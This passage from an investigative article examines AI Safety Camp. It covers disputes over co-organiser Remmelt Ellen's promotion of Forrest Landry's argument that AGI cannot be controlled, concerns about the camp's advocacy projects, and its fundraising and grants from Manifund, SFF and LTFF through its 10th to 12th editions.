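Most contentiously, Kwa questioned Ellen's ability to recognise good research. Ellen had repeatedly shared writing by Forrest Landry, an engineer who argues that AGI cannot be kept safe. Kwa was 90% sure that the writing was "crankery". He quoted Paul Christiano as saying that the scientific community would probably think the same, and noted that readers had voted one post down to −46. Some AISC work dealt directly with Landry's argument. Kwa added that he did not mean this as an attack on Ellen's character, and that Ellen might well have contributed substantially to the camp's past success.

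Ellen considered Christiano's remark exaggerated and asked Kwa to judge his published response to it on its reasoning. He added that, if Kwa wanted social proof, Landry had received $170,000 from SFF and had spent six hours discussing the argument with Anders Sandberg. Ellen thought the community was too quick to reject an unfamiliar argument with an unwelcome conclusion. He also admitted that he should not have shared some of the posts, because they were not polished enough and did not guide readers through the reasoning. He later published a summary of the argument, which he said was better received.

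Kwa replied that he could not follow Ellen's response and that, given his low opinion of Landry's work, he would not read more of it. Ellen asked him to consider even a 5% chance that the argument was right, since a proof that AGI cannot be controlled would change what the whole field should do. The exchange did not settle whether Landry's argument is sound, because Kwa was relying on other people's reactions to it, and Sandberg's interest and SFF's grant show only that some people thought it worth examining.

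The effect of this on AISC depended on how much of the camp Ellen controlled. Linsefors said that she and Ellen each chose the projects for their own stream, and that most projects were in Linsefors's. She thought alignment was probably possible and did not fully understand why Ellen disagreed, but said they worked very well together. Bushnaq recalled that Ellen had posted similar material during AISC6, but he had still found that camp "fantastic".

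Linsefors's own standard, however, was permissive. She favoured trying everything because she thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet had the idea that would solve alignment. If a lead gave a sensible account of a project's impact, she let participants decide whether it was worth their time. Her stream therefore did not depend on Ellen's judgement, but it lacked the stricter filtering that Habryka and Kwa wanted.

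Barnett worried about Ellen's stream for a different reason. He thought three of its four projects involved communication, politics or advocacy, and doing these badly could make people in AI safety look "crazy, uninformed, or careless". He also worried that newcomers might not realise how unusual the stream's views were within the field. He would have been happier with projects that studied a question first, such as a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies using their data, than with one that tried to start an underground coalition.

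Ellen answered that he had scoped each project carefully. One was an engineering project to specify the settings a model is designed for, another was journalism about the misuse of generative AI, and a third helped creative professionals bring cases under existing law. The last would assess possible campaigns to send messages to the US Congress, but not carry them out. He had considered it borderline and allowed it on condition that its lead recruit people with experience of policy communication, which the lead did.

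Barnett expected Ellen to be more careful in future and thought AISC was probably good on balance, but he remained fairly worried about poor advocacy. Hobbhahn found it hard to see how the camp could do net harm. The camp's low cost does less to address Barnett's concern than other concerns, because a cheap project can damage the field's reputation as easily as an expensive one.

### How AISC10 survived

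The appeal reached its threshold only after Ellen asked Manifund's staff to extend the deadline by two weeks. The first payout was $48,257, about $10,000 short of the cheaper budget. By late 2024, donors had given about $65,500.

Austin Chen of Manifund praised the organisers for raising money from many members of the effective altruism community instead of relying on one large grant from an established funder. There were 29 gifts by late 2024, but two of $15,000 each made up nearly half the money. The donors' comments show more goodwill than new scrutiny of the camp. Isaak Freeman, whom Ellen thanked for being the first to come forward, wrote that he had not evaluated the camp in depth but would be disappointed to see it stop.

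AISC9 finished in April 2024, and in the same month Linsefors announced that AISC10 would go ahead. A few months later Ellen reported that the organisers had found enough money to cover their back pay and AISC10's salaries, with some left over for stipends in low-income countries and a trial organiser. He did not say where the money came from.

AISC10 eventually cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends. The Manifund gifts amounted to about a third of the total. Ellen said they gave him and Linsefors the "mental and financial space" to start preparing the new edition before the rest of the money arrived.

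## The appeals for the 11th and 12th editions

The organisers began raising money for AISC11 before AISC10 started. Remmelt Ellen and colleagues published their appeal on 23 December 2024, asking for up to $300,000 and explaining what they would do with less.

| Amount raised | What the organisers would do | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Support projects without running a full edition | 10 |
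| $40,000 | Run AISC11 with two organisers | 25 |
| $70,000 | Add a third organiser | 35 |
| $300,000 | Also pay stipends | 40 |

The two cheapest options relied on about $21,000 left over from past camps. Including this money, Ellen and Kralisch would each get $18,000 at the first level and $30,500 at the second. Most of the $300,000 was for stipends, at the same rates as in the previous appeal. Leads had priority, followed by team members in low-income countries and then anyone else who said a stipend would help.

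Applications for AISC10 had risen by 65%, to 405, while the number of projects had risen by only 19%. Large grants were still scarce. SFF's "speculation grantors", who can make small early grants, had given $30,000 in the past year, but SFF had made no main grant. One person there described themselves to the organisers as "a big believer in this project". The general explanation was that SFF had about 100 projects to consider, and that money was tighter since Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, the network around the LessWrong forum.

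Linsefors was stepping back to an advisory role. Austin Chen of Manifund wondered whether lack of funding was the reason. She replied under Ellen's Manifund appeal that she was mainly tired of organising, as she usually is after running the same event a few times, and would be sad if AISC ended.

### The incubator and upkeep arguments

The organisers gave donors two reasons to pay for another edition. One was that AISC incubates ideas that few others support, including unusual approaches to alignment, research on the limits of controlling AI, neglected legal work and campaigns to slow AI down. They aimed this argument at funders who were unsure which approach would work, or who doubted that anyone would align AGI in time.

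Projects did not compete for places, and Linsefors expected most readers to dislike much of the list but to disagree about which projects were bad. She thought the same openness had let in both the projects Habryka disliked and the few he liked.

This is a good argument if some projects do very well and a stricter programme would have rejected them. AI Standards Lab clearly did well, but a stricter programme might have accepted Koen Holtman's project too, because he already had a role in European standards. Tristan Williams is a better example of someone who needed an open programme. He thought he was probably too inexperienced to lead a project at SPAR, another part-time remote programme, whereas AISC judged him largely on his idea. His project has had less visible success than Holtman's.

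The other reason was to keep AISC running. The organisers accepted that many programmes now trained newcomers, and that the field needed salaries and managers more than recruits. But they thought institutions might soon put far more money into AI safety and need people to hire. If Ellen and Kralisch had taken other jobs by then, someone would have to rebuild AISC from scratch, which they said would cost more than maintaining it.

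They did not estimate the cost of rebuilding. The cheapest option in the appeal, about $36,000 including the leftover money, is a rough guide to a year's upkeep, though it would also have supported ten projects. Three years at that rate would cost $108,000. Given how little the first camp cost, a new group of volunteers could probably start something similar for much less, but they would find it harder to replace the organisers' experience and a reputation that attracted 405 applications.

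Upkeep is also worth paying for only if the field will need such a programme and no one else will provide it. The need looks greater now than in 2024. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues that past efforts to bring people into the field had large and predictable effects. The writer's job is to fund such efforts, but the team has both surveyed and spoken to people in the field.

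It is less clear whether other programmes would replace AISC. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists many routes into the field for outsiders, but the best-known research programmes are full-time and in person. A roadmap that Larkin cites puts acceptance rates at 3–10% for selective full-time programmes and about 20% for part-time remote ones. AISC9, by comparison, had more than one team place for every two applications. Many of the people AISC takes would therefore struggle to get a place elsewhere, especially if they wanted to lead their own project or campaign against AI development. This makes AISC harder to replace than the number of alternatives suggests, though it doesn't show how much these people would gain from the programme.

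### Why donors held back

Chen gave $1,000 but was puzzled that other donors were not more enthusiastic. He had no first-hand knowledge of the camp's quality, and he disliked the polarisation he associated with calls to stop or pause AI. He said he might prefer AGI to come sooner. Ellen answered that slowing AI development would give alignment researchers more time and need not divide people. Linsefors also supported the Stop/Pause projects and had suggested listing them first on the website.

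In January 2025 a former participant who had founded effective altruism and AI safety groups in Hungary published a longer explanation on the EA Forum. They thought AISC had an excellent record but was badly structured and presented for fundraising. The participant had no grantmaking experience and had asked a few better-informed people for their views.

The critic's first complaint was that a donor could not support technical research without also supporting advocacy, or the reverse. Someone working in government might also find it risky to lead a project at an organisation that hosted protest groups. The critic suggested separate funding requests, or even moving advocacy into a separate organisation under Ellen, whose public positions they thought put grantmakers off. The critic's own two groups in Hungary raised money separately but shared one operations team.

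Ellen did not want the camp to split into factions raising money for themselves, or to end up with him and Kralisch on different pay. Each organiser spent at least half their time on work for the whole programme anyway. Ellen had given a similar answer when a commenter, gergo, asked about earmarking under the December 2024 *Funding Case*. Ellen thought restricting stipends to particular areas would take a lot of administration, but was not completely against it if it meant more people could receive them. One of the organisers agreed that Ellen's image was hurting fundraising, but said there would be no AISC without him and that worried donors could give anonymously. Anonymity protects a donor's reputation but doesn't help someone who objects to the advocacy itself.

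The critic also thought stipends were a poor use of scarce money, since SPAR managed without them. The critic had taken about $900 from AISC while waiting for a decision on their salary, and had not really needed it. Ellen replied that the current round offered $1,000 each to 42 people from low-income countries who had asked for it, and he thought most of it went to people who could use it to concentrate on their projects. The organisers had turned down 81 other requests. Chris Leong wrote that his stipend as a project lead had eased his money worries and let him focus on the work.

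These examples do not show how many people would drop out or do worse without a stipend. John Salter asked a similar question when Ellen reposted the appeal as *We don't want to post again* (2025). He suspected that stipends brought under 20% of the benefit for over 80% of the cost. Linsefors put stipends at 76% of the full budget. She did not estimate their benefit or answer his question about what participants would otherwise have done.

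The critic thought the weakest projects discouraged strong researchers from applying to lead one, but had not studied the projects closely and was relying on other people's opinions. They suggested that rejected leads could run study groups using an established curriculum instead. An organiser answered that AISC was trying to start worthwhile projects that would not otherwise happen, not to attract prominent researchers, who could find collaborators without it.

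The critic also thought AISC was widely misunderstood and wanted its appeals to answer common objections. The organisers had begun drafting something similar. The critic warned that donors might be staying away simply because other donors had. Bushnaq, who gave $5,500, suspected that AISC was just bad at fundraising and thought its usual funders had repeatedly misjudged it.

A commenter suggested that the $300,000 goal made small gifts look pointless, and that the organisers could not keep announcing that this might be the last camp. The commenter added that donors who rescued it would want to see it become more financially secure. An organiser replied that most of the proposed changes were speculative, and that AISC had found money every year since it began by running the programme they thought best. That record is some evidence that people value the camp, but it also gives donors a reason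 to doubt the next warning and to assume that somebody else will pay.

### The money for AISC11

The Manifund appeal eventually raised $45,115, just enough for the two-organiser version with 25 projects. AI Safety Camp listed 27 public projects when AISC11 ran in early 2026.

A larger sum came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for AISC, including $110,000 that AISC could claim only by raising the same amount from other donors by 31 March 2026. The remaining $90,000 had no such condition and included a $20,000 speculation grant. Jaan Tallinn provides the money and relies on evaluators called recommenders, who estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant.

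All of AISC's award came from the three recommenders on the "Freedom Track". The six on the main track could also have recommended funding for it but did not, and gave $289,000 to MATS. SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. The award therefore shows that AISC had a strong supporter, not that the evaluators as a group preferred it. AI Standards Lab and Holtman's research company jointly received $328,000, with support from two tracks.

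Nell Watson, one of the Freedom Track's recommenders, had given $200 to AISC's Manifund appeal and written that the camp had supported Watson's projects over several editions. Watson also led a project at AISC11. SFF publishes only the total for each track, so it is unclear whether Watson took part in the decision on AISC.

AI Safety Camp told donors that SFF's offer to match their gifts showed its confidence in the programme. However, applicants chose whether to take part of their award as matching funds, and doing so improved their ranking. The matching did make gifts worth more to AISC, because SFF would otherwise have kept the matching money for a while and then spent it elsewhere.

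The organisers also changed their position on earmarking. In the matching drive before AISC11, they let anyone giving at least $5,000 choose an area of work. Of the first $20,000, two donors gave a total of $15,000 for Stop/Pause projects and a third gave $5,000 without restrictions. The critic had expected separate funding to help donors who liked the research but not the advocacy. The first donors to use the option funded advocacy instead, though three gifts are too few to show that the critic was wrong.

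### Where the "gold standard" praise came from

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was another Freedom Track recommender, and his praise appears in the AISC11 and AISC12 appeals. The AISC12 appeal dates it November 2025, while the earlier ones date it November 2024. Both dates are defensible, because *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) described AISC as "by all accounts" the gold standard for its type of programme, and *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) repeated the passage word for word. The later version still named Linsefors as one of the leaders, so it should not count as a new assessment.

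He based it on what other people had told him and on his own liking for the format. As an SFF recommender, he had come across AISC's application, but he warned that he had not had time to investigate the organisations properly. He gave AISC his highest confidence rating, which means only that he was confident it was "at least a good pick".

The appeals also leave out Mowshowitz's doubts about talent funnels in general. He said he would start with AISC if he were going to back one, but in 2024 he was sceptical of giving such programmes priority because he saw more good organisations than money to fund them. A year later he was somewhat less sceptical. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have large sums to donate, and he thought extra money could help programmes that were careful not to become recruiting channels for AI companies, a risk that also concerns AISC's organisers.

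Since Mowshowitz was a recommender on the track that funded AISC, his praise and the SFF award may not be independent. But he wrote that he had given talent programmes low priority in the 2025 round, so the money may have come mainly from someone else.

### AISC12 and the closure of the LTFF

In its appeal for the next edition, AI Safety Camp set a core budget of $126,000 for organisers' pay and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. This is about twice the $61,000 that Ellen and Kralisch had offered to run AISC11 on. Another $54,000 would let the organisers plan further ahead and look for a third organiser. The budget does not mention participant stipends. The organisers also planned to examine the assumptions behind each research proposal more rigorously, which would address one of the main complaints about the camp, and to support more work on slowing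 AI development, which could put off donors such as Chen.

In January 2026, AI Safety Camp's Manifund page showed a goal of $90,000 and no pledges. SFF still had $90,000 available for matching, so reaching the goal would have paid for the whole $180,000 plan. A later copy of the appeal listed $50,000 in remaining matching money, so donors had given another $40,000 in qualifying donations. With the match, this came to $80,000, still well short of the core budget. Searches found no final total.

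The programme has nevertheless continued. Larkin's list, dated 4 November 2026, gives 13 to 29 November as the period for team applications. On AISC's usual timetable, project leads would choose their teams in December for a start in January 2027. The AISC12 appeal names Kralisch as the contact for research and Ellen for Stop/Pause projects, as at AISC11.

By then LTFF had announced that it was closing. *Closing the LTFF* explained that other grantmakers now covered much of the same ground and that the fund's managers had more valuable uses for their time. It added that some of the most exciting grants, including those to individuals and for work close to policy, had been legally complicated for the fund's parent organisation.

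AISC had already lost LTFF's support, so LTFF's closure affects teams looking for money after the camp more than it affects AISC itself. LTFF had given $179,000 to six of the eleven projects on the organisers' list of follow-on grants. Its replacement at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, will take applications at any time and make small grants to individuals and new organisations. These terms suit a team leaving AISC better than an established programme like AISC, although the fund also supports training and other field-building.

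Up to three quarters of LTFF's remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme started by Oliver Habryka, who had recommended against funding AISC. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute between $15 million and $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. It uses the same process as SFF, in which each funder chooses which evaluators to trust, so Habryka's opinion need not decide the outcome. Tallinn is among the funders, and AISC won its 2025 award under this process without any support from the main track.
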